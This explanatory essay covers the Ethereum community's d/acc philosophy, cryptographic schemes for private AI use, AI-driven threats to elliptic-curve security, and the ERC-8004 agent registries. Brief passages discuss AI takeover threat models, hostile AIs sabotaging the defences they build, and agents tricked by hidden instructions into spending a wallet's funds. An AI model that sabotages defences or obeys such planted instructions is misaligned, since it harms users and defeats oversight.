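# The Ethereum community's turn to d/acc and cryptography as answers to AI

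## What d/acc says and how Ethereum builders took it up

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in common. It records payments in its own currency, ether, and runs programs that no single party can change. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit, funds and coordinates much of the research and development. Neither the foundation nor Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum as a teenager, owns the network. Buterin's considerable authority now rests mostly on what he writes and says. DL News found an "almost religious quality" in his presence at Devconnect, a conference for Ethereum developers held in Buenos Aires in November 2025.

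In November 2023 Buterin proposed "d/acc", an approach of speeding up technologies that defend people and spread power while being careful with those that attack people or concentrate power. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" is short for acceleration.

Buterin (2023) wrote *My techno-optimism* in response to a quarrel in the technology industry, and looked for a position between the two sides. A month earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a "techno-optimist manifesto". He called for fresh enthusiasm about technology, named markets and capitalism as the means of building it, and attacked what he saw as an ideology that fears change and wants to keep the world as it is. A related online movement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", wanted faster progress in all technology, including AI. The other side feared that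 AI might kill everyone and wanted to slow it down. Buterin also had Ethereum developers in mind. He told the podcast of the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours in 2024 that they had begun to wonder what the point of their work was while AI advanced so quickly.

### The 2023 essay

Buterin begins with a view close to Andreessen's, that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm. He points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, where the two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward all show up as dips, but the overall rise is far larger than any of them. He disagrees with Andreessen about what produced the gains, arguing that the profit motive alone would not have led to some of them. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap because engineers, companies and states worked for decades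 to make them so.

Buterin makes an exception for AI, for three reasons. First, it may be a new kind of mind and not just another tool, and almost any goal would give a superintelligent system reason to gather resources and protect itself from humans. (He put the chance of extinction or something similar at about 10% in 2023, and at 8% or 9% in early 2024.) Second, people who survived might live as the pets of their machines. Third, AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Rulers have always had limited attention, as in the Chinese proverb he cites, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", and they have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Buterin reasons that if OpenAI could serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, then a political elite of 500, or a board of five, could control a whole country, using AI to read the surveillance footage and robots to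 replace soldiers who might refuse orders.

Buterin's list of defences covers four fields. Large-scale physical defence mainly means keeping power, food and internet access available when supply chains break, because broken supply chains would probably cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. Biological defence means filtered indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that local workshops can make. He divides digital defence into two fields by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers attacks where they agree at once, such as a thief breaking into a wallet, while information defence covers scams and misinformation, which leave more room for dispute. His favourite example of information defence is Community Notes, the system on the social network X that favours corrections rated as helpful by users from opposite political camps.

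Buterin admits that none of this deals with superintelligent AI itself. For that he suggests tools that keep a human involved at each step, then brain-computer interfaces, and eventually a merger of people and machines. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, was doubtful and compared the idea to building an aircraft around a bird to cross the Atlantic quickly. Buterin replied that intelligence is a more social skill than flight, and that today's models already consist of what they learned from human text and video.

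The case for d/acc rests on four claims: some technologies favour defence over attack, people can choose which technologies to speed up, concentrated control is a danger on the scale of runaway AI, and cryptography can protect people without a third party that everyone has to trust.

### Telling defence from attack

Buterin's evidence that defence shapes politics comes mostly from geography. Mountains helped Switzerland stay free while hostile powers surrounded it, whereas people on the open steppe had to conquer or be conquered. He thinks technology can offer the kind of protection that mountains do. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, liked the vision but expected it to be very hard to separate defensive technologies from offensive ones, because most have both uses. Nuclear states, for example, describe their weapons as defensive. A group can also kill people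 by withholding a vaccine, but nobody would call the vaccine offensive for that reason. Buterin had already conceded that the boundary is fuzzy, and compared "defence" with "freedom", a word that is still useful although people disagree about exactly what it covers. That answer works well for air filters but less well for AI, which is an input to nearly every other technology on the list.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, turned this into a sharper objection, which Wiblin put to Buterin. Dai argued that AI will speed up research in every field at once, and that a single field favouring attack could be enough to end humanity. Buterin answered that strong defence in one field can make up for weakness in another. Cannon defeated castles, but he thought it unclear whether warfare as a whole favours the attacker more now than it did a thousand years ago. This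 is a weak example, since his own essay counts nuclear weapons as favouring offence. His argument about software was stronger. If everyone had a perfect bug finder, developers would run it before release and attackers would find nothing left to exploit. But as Wiblin pointed out, nobody can patch a human body the way a developer patches code. Buterin granted that the transition could be rough even if the eventual outcome was safe.

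Nielsen's main worry was that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that are easy to make, able to wreck civilisation, and impossible to govern once people know how to make them. He found d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, he thought it was a good start but left out the central problem of how to avoid discovering them.

The argument resumed in 2025 over *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others. In one branch of the scenario, superintelligent AI wipes out humanity by 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepted much of the timeline for the sake of argument but disputed the ending, because people would also have better defences by then. He wanted defences that protect potential victims, or "armor the sheep", without having to stop every attacker. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo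 (2025) shared this preference but noted that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because armour for everyone is not feasible. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski observed that the strongest AIs would build the defences, and that hostile AIs could build them badly. Tom Davidson, another participant, thought staff might catch this by comparing an AI's list of promising defences with one that human experts had drawn up separately. Kokotajlo doubted that the staff would ever agree on what a gap between the lists meant.

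Whether defensive technology helps depends largely on whether somebody outside the leading company has a trustworthy AI nearly as strong as the leader's. Kokotajlo expected that defenders would be unable to make up a six-month lead. Davidson thought a gap of that size would be fine, since an attacker also needs years to build physical infrastructure.

### Choosing what to speed up

The example of the ozone layer shows that people can steer technology when they agree on a harm, but not who pays for defences against harms that have not happened yet. Nielsen wrote that safety is largely a public good and that markets undersupply public goods; the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. He wanted to know exactly how Buterin would change the market, and found no answer in the essay.

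Buterin told 80,000 Hours that funding was one of the two criticisms he heard most. He replied that the people who build technology are far from pure profit-maximisers. Many want to save the world, and to be the ones who save it, so a good account of what is worth building can redirect them without any new law. His own example from public health counts against him, though. After Covid, by his estimate, a whole set of measures such as cleaner indoor air needed no coercion and at most $5 billion of government money, and governments still did not act. Some private money has followed the idea. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator with offices in London and San Francisco, launched a programme called "def/acc at EF" after reading the essay, with a stipend for twelve weeks and an option to invest $250,000 in each company. (The initials mislead: Entrepreneur First has nothing to do with the Ethereum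 Foundation.)

The other common criticism was that defences that take decades to build are of little use if superintelligence arrives in five years. Buterin replied that his own estimates ranged from five to five hundred years, so some work made sense for every timeline, and that anyone who won a delay would still need a way to use the extra time. He also conceded that some sectors might have to slow down.

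His view on that last point has changed a great deal. His 2023 essay opened with the harm done by delay. In a January 2025 follow-up that Bitcoinist quoted, he wrote that "we can't just accelerate the good" and discussed legal liability and a "soft pause", a temporary cut in the world's industrial AI computing. By November 2026, he backed slowing the race to build AI data centres, as Francis reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* (2026).

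### One controller or many

Buterin ran polls on three platforms to show how little people trust a central authority with AI. He asked his followers whether they would prefer a ten-year delay in AI for everyone or a monopoly with a ten-year head start. The monopolist was a corporation, a government or a multinational body, depending on the poll. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The samples were small, and Nielsen pointed to a bigger flaw. People who follow the founder of a currency outside state control probably dislike central control already. The polls are good evidence of what Buterin's audience fears, but they hardly help in judging how large the danger is.

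He made a better argument in the interview. People tend to picture their own government in charge of the world's AI, so he asked them to picture a random major government instead, such as the American, Russian or Chinese one. Distrust of central power then no longer looks peculiar to libertarians, because most states share it. Wiblin agreed that the fear was reasonable and attributed his own relative calm to growing up in well-run Australia. He still thought some centralisation might be the lesser evil, given the risk from runaway AI.

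The usual alternative to a single controller is many competing AIs, which Buterin calls "polytheistic AI". He doubts that it would last. Two systems that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same ratio of power. But if growth speeds up as a system becomes stronger, a small lead widens, and one large breakthrough could put the leader out of reach. He had learned from Ethereum how much work it takes to maintain a balance, because the network share of Prysm, once the dominant program for running it, fell from over 70% to under 45% only through deliberate effort. Nielsen was just as sceptical, since information markets tend towards one or a few winners.

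Buterin, who proposed d/acc, thinks the most obvious remedy for the danger it describes is unstable, and he is still looking for a better one. In an essay that EconoTimes described in *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he rejected a plan for safety-minded companies to gain a decisive lead and then press for a worldwide halt. He argued instead for wider defensive capacity, splitting up model weights and broader access to open-weight AI.

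### Protection without a referee

D/acc uses cryptography to establish trust without a central authority. Buterin's main tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a short proof that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. A traveller could prove that she holds a valid passport from a given country without revealing her identity. A website could ask for a similar proof instead of a CAPTCHA. A visitor would get the same pseudonym each time, so nobody could pose as a thousand people, and the site would never learn the visitor's name.

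However, the proof is only as trustworthy as the passport's issuer. Buterin knows that genuine identities can also be bought. A buyer could pay villagers $35 each for the digital identities they receive after an eye scan, and every one would pass the cryptographic check. He therefore wants voting and funding systems that limit the damage from captured accounts. In one of his designs for dividing matching funds among public projects, fraud is still possible, but an attacker who controls *k* identities can extract at most a constant times *k*².

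Nielsen raised a different problem, that technology gives control to the people who make the tools, even when the tools are open source. Hardly anyone has the skill to rewrite an open-source browser, even though everyone is allowed to. A user who cannot read the code must trust a group of programmers instead of a company.

### From essay to Ethereum programme

Nielsen also disliked how visions with good labels gather tribes, writing that "tribe is often the enemy of good thought". Other readers complained that the essay was so long and varied that they could not find its guiding principle. Andreessen and an account devoted to AI doom both shared it with approval, and Wiblin said a cynic might attribute this to the essay not choosing a side. Buterin conceded part of this criticism. He said that when he publishes an idea, Ethereum projects tend to describe whatever they were already doing as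 a contribution to it. He guessed that the response is 10% changed behaviour and 90% new narrative, and added that the same holds for any ideology. The figures are a quip, but they are a reason to look for work that would not exist without d/acc when assessing its uptake.

The first big d/acc gathering was *d/acc Discovery Day*, a community-led session at Devcon, the main Ethereum developer conference. Buterin and three others organised the session, which CryptoRank dates to 14 November 2024. Its seven themes included "crypto as security technology", decentralised AI, pandemic prevention, brain technology and physical resilience. Buterin opened with a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024), and the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado joined him for the closing panel. He was most pleased that people from very different fields had met.

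More such days followed. The agenda of d/acc Day (2025), at Devconnect in Buenos Aires, gives a fair idea of who took part. Flashbots, a company that builds infrastructure for Ethereum transactions, presented a project to reduce how much users of trusted hardware have to trust its maker. Fhenix spoke about computing on encrypted data, Agora about finding common ground in large groups, and others about long Covid, clean air and food losses. None of the 26 items on the programme has AI in its title. The builders were offering general tools for security, privacy and health, and most of that work would have made sense even if Buterin had never written about AI.

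He made the link explicit in February 2026. Anatoly Yakovenko, a founder of the rival blockchain Solana, had suggested that he "work on AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence. Buterin objected to the phrase, which to him meant doing what somebody else would do two months later anyway. He preferred "choosing a positive direction", and his post, which *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision* summarises, named four:

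- Private AI tools. Users run models on their own machines, or pay for remote ones in a way that does not link one request to the next, and their software checks the evidence a server supplies about how it handled the request.
- An economic layer for AI agents, meaning AI systems that act for a user. Agents hire and pay one another, put down deposits, build reputations and settle disputes on Ethereum. The Foundation has a group for this, the dAI team.
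- AI that checks things for the user. A local model reads the code of an application, works out what a transaction would really do, and warns the user before she signs.
- Better markets and governance. Prediction markets and elaborate voting schemes have always demanded more attention than people can spare, and AI could supply it.

The third item changes the most. "Don't trust; verify" is an old slogan among cryptographers, but it never described ordinary users, who do not read code. A capable assistant would partly answer Nielsen's point about toolmakers, if the user can run a good enough model herself and has reason to trust it. The agent economy and the voting schemes look more like established Ethereum projects with new users. The scope has also narrowed, as all four directions are in the digital half of d/acc and none covers air, vaccines or power supplies.

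Buterin explained the motive in his talks that year. In February he told a developer who had announced a self-directed AI agent that "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI was bad for the world (ForkLog, *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, 2026). In a March talk, *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) asked for AI that works as "a bicycle for the mind", not as a car in which the passenger falls asleep. He worried that a few similar models, trained on the same data or on one another's output, would make the world more uniform. In May, on a podcast from Andreessen's own firm, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*) discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that offer safety without taking away freedom.

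Buterin also warned in March that if an agent has the private key to a wallet so that it can buy coffee, something on the internet may trick it into spending the rest of the money. He wants to limit what an agent may do alone and have a human or an independent model confirm anything beyond those limits. In Singapore in October, according to FintecDaily's *Vitalik新加坡演讲* (2026), he predicted that AI would become the normal way to use a blockchain, and he named hidden instructions and misread intentions as the new risks. He expects the old crypto saying "not your keys, not your coins" to be succeeded by "not your silicon, not your keys", because a key is only as safe as the chip that holds it.

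## How cryptography could protect people who use AI

Private AI tools, the first of Buterin's four directions, can offer three kinds of protection that people often confuse. A tool can hide who is asking, hide what they ask, or prove which model answered. It can provide one of these protections without the others. For example, a company can serve an anonymous customer and still read every question, or prove which model it ran while storing the whole conversation under the customer's name.

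### Hiding who asks

Customers who use a commercial AI model through their own software normally send an API key with each request, a code that points to their account and from there to a payment method. The provider can therefore join years of prompts into one profile. On 1 October 2026 the Ethereum Foundation and the Open Anonymity Project, an open-source group that works on private AI, launched zkAPI to separate the payment from the prompts. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation launches zkAPI to let users pay for AI models*, set out the steps, which would look like this for an invented customer called Maya:

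1. Maya deposits 50 USDC, a token worth about a dollar apiece, in a vault, which is a program on Ethereum that holds funds. The vault records her balance as a private note.
2. Her computer produces a zero-knowledge proof that a funded note backs her request. The proof does not reveal which note.
3. A zkAPI server checks the proof and gives her a temporary API key with a spending cap of, say, $5.
4. She sends 40 prompts directly to the model provider with that key. They cost $3.20 in total.
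5. When the key expires, the server deducts $3.20 from her private balance, which leaves $46.80. A serial number called a nullifier stops her from spending the old note a second time.

To make the proof, Maya's software turns the claim "I hold a note with enough money in it" into a long list of equations that can be solved only if the claim is true. It encodes the secret numbers that solve them in polynomials and produces a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the polynomials without revealing them. Checking at one random point is then enough, because two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a million and there are about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, a false claim passes with a probability of roughly 2⁻²³⁴. The software also mixes in random numbers beforehand so that the values at that point don't reveal Maya's secrets.

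Anyone can see on Ethereum that Maya's address put 50 USDC in the vault. The payment server's data shows that somebody with a funded note spent $3.20. The model provider sees 40 prompts but no account. According to the Ethereum Foundation, neither the server nor the provider can connect the spending to the requests. The provider can still tell that the 40 prompts belong together, since they came with the same key. The proof hides Maya only among the other people with funded notes, so it gives her little privacy if the vault has three customers.

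Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, had proposed a stricter version in February. (Davide Crapis leads the Foundation's dAI team.) In their design every request uses its own numbered ticket, so that the provider cannot link even two prompts to each other. The customer deposits an amount *D*, each ticket reserves the most a request could cost, *C*, and the server refunds whatever the request did not use. If *R* is the sum of her refunds so far, she may use ticket number *i*, counting from zero, only if she can prove that

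(*i* + 1) × *C* ≤ *D* + *R*.

A user who deposits $10 could make 20 requests without refunds if the maximum charge per request is $0.50. If each request costs only $0.10 and the difference is refunded, she can make 96 requests before her balance, now $0.40, is too low to cover the maximum for another.

Under the same design, a customer who uses a ticket twice can lose their deposit. Each request includes one point on a straight line, *y* = *k* + *ax*, where *k* is the customer's secret key, the slope *a* depends on the ticket, and *x* depends on the message. One point reveals nothing about *k*. Two different messages sent with the same ticket give two points on the same line, which are enough to calculate *k*. If the points are (2, 13) and (5, 22), the slope is 3 and the key is 13 − 3 × 2 = 7. Real keys are far too long to guess, but anyone who calculates one this way can take the deposit.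 Crapis and Buterin also suggested a second deposit, which the server can destroy if a customer asks for something like instructions for a weapon. The server can't keep this deposit, so it earns nothing by making false accusations.

Readers of the proposal found several leaks. One noted in the discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits* that the deposit is a public transaction. If Maya bought her tokens on an exchange that checks identity documents, observers can work out that she pays for private AI before she has asked a question. Omar Espejel, a former machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, argued that the server could sort anonymous requests by customer, using traces such as how long each answer is and how quickly it starts. He cited a flaw in vLLM, a common program for serving models, that let an attacker tell with high accuracy whether two requests began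 with the same few words. The developers have since fixed it, and matching two openings is much easier than recognising a person. Espejel proposed selling requests in a few fixed sizes, which he estimated would cost 20% to 40% more. He also showed that a revised version of the protocol would have let the server follow a customer from one request to the next through her encrypted balance, and Crapis corrected the flaw.

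None of this strictly needs a blockchain. Chainbound's *Private API Credits* proposes blind signatures, which let a provider sign a token without seeing it, so the provider cannot recognise the token when the customer spends it. Some readers of the February proposal doubted there was a market for either approach. One wrote that OpenAI already sells credits and could not accept anonymous customers under anti-money-laundering rules. A supporter hoped that smaller, privacy-minded providers would go first and that the large ones would follow to keep their customers.

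Prompts can also reveal who a customer is. In July 2026 an AI-assisted analysis used Buterin's habits of thought to identify him as an anonymous contributor to an Ethereum proposal. He was easy to identify because he has published a great deal and few people write Ethereum proposals. Most customers have published much less, but many have talked to an AI company under their own names for years, so that company has the writing sample it would need to recognise them when they return through zkAPI. Maya could have a small model on her own computer reword each prompt, which might disguise her style but would do little to hide the way she thinks.

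One participant in the discussion answered that nobody rejects encrypted web traffic just because websites can recognise browsers by other means. This is a fair point, because unlinked payments remove a ready-made record with the customer's name on it and split her writing into smaller pieces, each of which gives less evidence of who wrote it. A provider that wants to identify her has to guess, and may guess wrong. This gives some protection to a customer who asks about restaurants one day and overthrowing a government the next, and doesn't want both on one file, but much less to someone the provider is already looking for.

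### Hiding the question and checking the model

Four methods can protect the prompt, prove which model answered, or do both.

| Method | Can an outside operator read the prompt? | Can the user check the model? | What the user must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model locally | No, there is no outside operator | Yes | Her own computer and the file she downloaded | Expensive hardware or a weaker model |
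| Homomorphic encryption | No | Not by itself | The mathematics and the software | Very slow computation |
| Trusted hardware | Not if the chip is sound | Yes, if the chip is sound | The chip's maker, and whoever can touch the machine | A small slowdown |
| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Yes | Yes | The mathematics, and the published fingerprint of the model | Slow proving |

Running a model locally also hides the user's identity, so it is the simplest solution for anyone who can afford the hardware. One reader of the February proposal estimated that the hardware to run a top model costs around $50,000, and found that the model on their own high-end machine was far behind the top models. Users can also run only open-weights models locally, those whose parameters the developer has published.

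With homomorphic encryption, the user encrypts her prompt, the server computes on the encrypted numbers, and only she can decrypt the result. The server can add and multiply encrypted numbers, but it has to approximate the language model's other operations. Each multiplication also adds noise, which the server must reduce before it corrupts the result. *THOR* (Moon et al., 2024) took about ten minutes on one graphics processor to run BERT-base on an encrypted text of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. BERT-base, a language model from 2018, has 110 million parameters, and today's leading models are thousands of times larger.

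Trusted hardware is much faster. The chip has a sealed area with its own signing key, and signs a statement of what code is running there. The user's software checks the signature against the maker's certificate, compares the code with a published version, and encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed area can read it. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests to language models. However, *TEE.fail* (Chuang et al., 2025) extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD server chips by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost under $1,000. Somebody with a stolen key can sign a false statement about what a machine is running. The attack requires physical access, which the company operating the servers has, and that is the company the user wanted protection from.

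In November 2026 Buterin called for chips that are open to physical inspection. Outsiders could then look for back doors that a maker had hidden in the design. Inspection would not stop an operator from tapping a chip that has no back door, and inspecting one chip is weak evidence about others unless outsiders choose which ones to open.

With a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the customer doesn't have to trust a chip. The operator publishes a commitment to the model's parameters. For each answer, it proves that it knows parameters that match the commitment and produce this answer from the customer's input. A customer who pays for a large model can therefore check that the company hasn't quietly switched to a cheaper one. "Zero-knowledge" here usually means that the customer learns nothing about the parameters, but the operator can still read the prompt.

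Such a proof does not show that the model is safe or honest, or that its answer is true. A model that lies will lie in exactly the same way with a valid proof attached. Nor does the proof show that the committed model is the one which the company advertised, or which an outside evaluator tested, unless somebody independent has tied the commitment to that model. It also covers only the input it names. If the company adds hidden instructions to the prompt, the statement has to include a commitment to those too, or the customer cannot know whether they have changed. (Proofs about how a company trained a model are a separate problem.)

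These proofs are slow to produce because models do so much arithmetic. A model with eight billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion operations for every token it writes. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), an early landmark, proved one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (Qu et al., 2025) brought the time for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, below 25 seconds. *zkPyTorch* (Xie et al., 2025) reported about 150 seconds per token for the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take almost 21 hours to prove. More hardware would shorten this, but the customer would have to pay for it.

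Proofs of Ethereum's own transactions are much further along. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Says AI Could Speed Upgrade Work* describes a trial in which a proof for a whole block of transactions took six or seven seconds, within the 12 seconds between blocks, but the engineer reporting the results told operators not to rely on the proofs yet. Trusted hardware is the only one of these methods that is fast enough today for private use of a large model on somebody else's computer, but it also requires the most trust. Proofs of inference make more sense for small models, or for spot checks where a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

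### Whether cryptography still favours the defender

Cryptography is part of d/acc because it gives defenders an unusual advantage. A slightly longer key adds almost no work for its owner and can make an attacker's work millions of times harder. But this holds only while nobody finds a mathematical shortcut, and AI has become very good at mathematics. Buterin raised this problem on 8 October 2026. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reported that he was especially worried about cryptography based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Homomorphic encryption and one of the main signature schemes meant to withstand quantum computers both depend on lattices. Buterin also told people not to rush their funds into new wallets.

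Two months later attention moved to elliptic curves, the mathematics behind most of Ethereum's signatures and many of its zero-knowledge proofs. Multiplying a known point on such a curve by a secret number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is supposed to be infeasible. Anthropic and OpenAI had used their models to find cryptographic weaknesses, and had told the US government about them but published no details. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, which in their view pose no immediate threat to the public. Torpey (2026), in *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'*, found that most outside cryptographers guessed the findings involved an attack on elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer,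 but disagreed about how serious it was.

On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers could attack BN254, a curve used in cryptography (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Justin Drake, a researcher at the Foundation, advised people to "assume it is cooked". The Foundation said Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe, but urged people to withdraw their money from Tornado Cash, a service that mixes deposits to hide who paid whom and that uses BN254 in its proofs. Within about three hours, more than 5,000 ether, worth some $7.4 million, left its two largest pools. An attacker who breaks the curve could forge a proof of a deposit that never happened and withdraw other people's funds. Past payments would stay secret, because the genuine proofs would still not reveal who made them.

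Later that day Buterin said that another curve, BLS12-381, was "no longer comfortably safe" and "maybe within nation-state reach". This is in tension with the Foundation's assurance about Ethereum itself, because the network's validators, the computers that vote on which transactions to accept, sign their votes with BLS12-381, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures*. Ordinary payments use a third curve, secp256k1.

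Nobody has published an attack on BN254 or BLS12-381 that would justify these warnings. Buterin said he was relying on informal networks of people who knew about the attacks and had been right before. He added that nobody with direct knowledge would yet say anything useful in public. Ian Miers, a co-inventor of the private currency Zcash, had heard the same thing third-hand, but this adds little evidence if the rumours came from one source. Drake linked the BN254 warning to the AI companies' findings, but Torpey found nothing public that clearly connects them.

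Charles Guillemet, the chief technology officer of the wallet maker Ledger, complained that the Foundation's warning "names no attack, no cost, no security level". Buterin had put BN254 at about 78 bits of security, which means an attack would take around 2⁷⁸ steps. Earlier research had already lowered the estimate to about 100 bits, so his figure would cut the number of steps by a further factor of roughly four million. Guillemet traced the number to CurveSmash, a public challenge site that had not accepted any of the attacks people submitted, and whose scores do not account for the enormous memory an attack would need. He still thought it was legitimate to warn users. Ariel Gabizon, who co-created a widely used proof system called PLONK, saw no reason why the known weakness of BN254 should combine with a new attack on elliptic curves. If he is right, adding the two together understates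 BN254's security. The warnings are a decent reason to move money out of an old contract, which costs little, but they do not show that anyone can break either curve.

Buterin argues that defenders can regain the advantage with hash-based cryptography and AI-written formal verification. A hash function scrambles any input into a short string and has much less mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit than an elliptic curve. Crapis and Buterin's February design already specified a type of proof that depends on hashes. Replacing the validators' signatures is harder. Ethereum can merge thousands of BLS signatures into one of 96 bytes. A single hash-based signature takes up a few kilobytes and can't be merged that way, so the network would need zero-knowledge proofs to compress many of them. Buterin said that developers had spent five weeks reworking Ethereum's plans to make the change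 "as soon as practically possible", and the Foundation is moving resources to it. As of 6 December, the developers had neither a final replacement nor a deadline.

Formal verification means writing a computer-checkable proof that a program meets its specification. This used to take experts years. Now an AI can write the proof, and nobody has to trust the AI, because a small, well-understood program checks each step. In an interview on 4 November, Buterin said that by the standards of five years earlier, the planned overhaul of Ethereum might have taken 20 years without AI. AI-written proofs are a good answer to the worry that a rushed replacement would be full of bugs, but a weaker answer to the worry about new mathematics. Somebody could still break the scheme that a verified program implements, because the scheme's security proof assumes that the underlying problem is hard.

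Replacing old cryptography also protects money better than privacy. Ethereum can stop accepting an old kind of signature, and forgeries made after that are useless. But an encrypted prompt that somebody has intercepted and stored stays exposed to any attack discovered later, even if the network has since switched to new encryption.

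## The Ethereum Foundation's money and its plan for AI agents

Davide Crapis, who co-wrote the February design for private payments, announced the Ethereum Foundation's dAI team on 15 September 2025. The Defiant's *Ethereum Joins the Race to Become the AI Economy's Base Layer* reported that the team would work to let AI agents pay each other and follow rules without intermediaries, with Ethereum as their "preferred settlement and coordination layer". It would also develop a decentralised AI stack, so that future AI does not depend on a few companies. In a post quoted in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum aims to be settlement layer for AI agents*, Crapis described the purpose as "making sure humans keep agency". Progress on payments does not automatically make AI less centralised, because an agent that pays without an intermediary can still rely on a model run by OpenAI or Anthropic for every decision.

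### How one agent hires another

The team's best-known project is ERC-8004, a draft standard for programs on Ethereum that help agents decide whom to trust. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) set out the first version in August 2025. It has three registries, or public lists, for identities, reviews and independent checks.

Suppose Maya's agent needs a contract translated from Portuguese. It searches the Identity Registry, where every agent has a numbered token that its owner can sell. The token points to a file with the agent's name, a description of what it does and the web addresses where it accepts jobs. Maya's agent finds a translator, looks up its reviews in the Reputation Registry, and sends it the job over A2A, a messaging protocol for agents that Google started.

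Payment goes through x402, a separate protocol led by the crypto exchange Coinbase. The web has long had a code, 402, for "Payment Required", which hardly anyone used. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains how x402 revives it. The translator's server answers the request with the code, a price and a wallet address. If the price is 40 cents, Maya's agent signs a permission to move 40 cents of USDC. A company called a facilitator submits the permission to the blockchain and pays the network fee, and the server delivers the translation.

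Maya's agent can then post a review consisting of a number, up to two labels such as "uptime", and an optional link to a file that may contain the payment receipt. If a mistake would be expensive, the translator could also ask a validator to check the work and record a score from 0 to 100 in the Validation Registry. The validator might redo the job after putting down a deposit, which it loses if it reports dishonestly, or it might check a trusted-hardware statement or a proof of inference. However, *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy, noted in September that the developers had withdrawn this registry for rework. For now, agents have to rely on reviews or arrange their own checks.

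### Registrations and real customers

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted 173,473 registered agents on three networks by 13 May 2026. The networks were Ethereum itself, Base, which is a cheaper network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum, and BNB Smart Chain, a separate blockchain that runs the same kind of programs. Their results differ a great deal between the three:

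| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviews from wallets that look coordinated | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Reviewed agents with no other reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

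By these percentages, only about 12,000 of the 173,473 agents had a valid file that offered any service, and some of those services may not work. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counts 238,206 agents on BNB Smart Chain, far more than Xiong and colleagues do, but fewer than they do on Ethereum and on Base. A different cut-off date cannot explain both gaps, so the totals are approximate.

In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found no client on record for about 95% of the 34,019 agents registered on Ethereum by 9 June, and agents rarely reviewed each other. A reader replied that much of the activity might happen off the blockchain. If so, those customers are doing without the on-chain reviews.

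The payment totals overstate independent trade. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. In 21% of them, the money went from a wallet to itself or around a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, which could be a company's internal bookkeeping and not necessarily fraud. At most $20.3 million could have been independent trade, and the researchers could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name, so the true figure lies somewhere between the two. There were also few sellers, as 25,163 listings on Base led to just 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that monthly volume peaked in late 2025 and has fallen since.

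### Fake reviews and multiple identities

Under Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an agent's owner cannot review it from the wallet that owns it, but can open another wallet and review it from there. An earlier revision required an agent to sign a permission before a client could review it. The deployed version dropped this requirement, which makes it easier for strangers to post fake reviews but prevents agents from blocking bad reviews by refusing permission.

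The Reputation Registry can return a plain average of the reviews that a caller selects, and it accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has *n* reviews with an average of *m*, one new review can move the average to any target *t* if its score is

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*.

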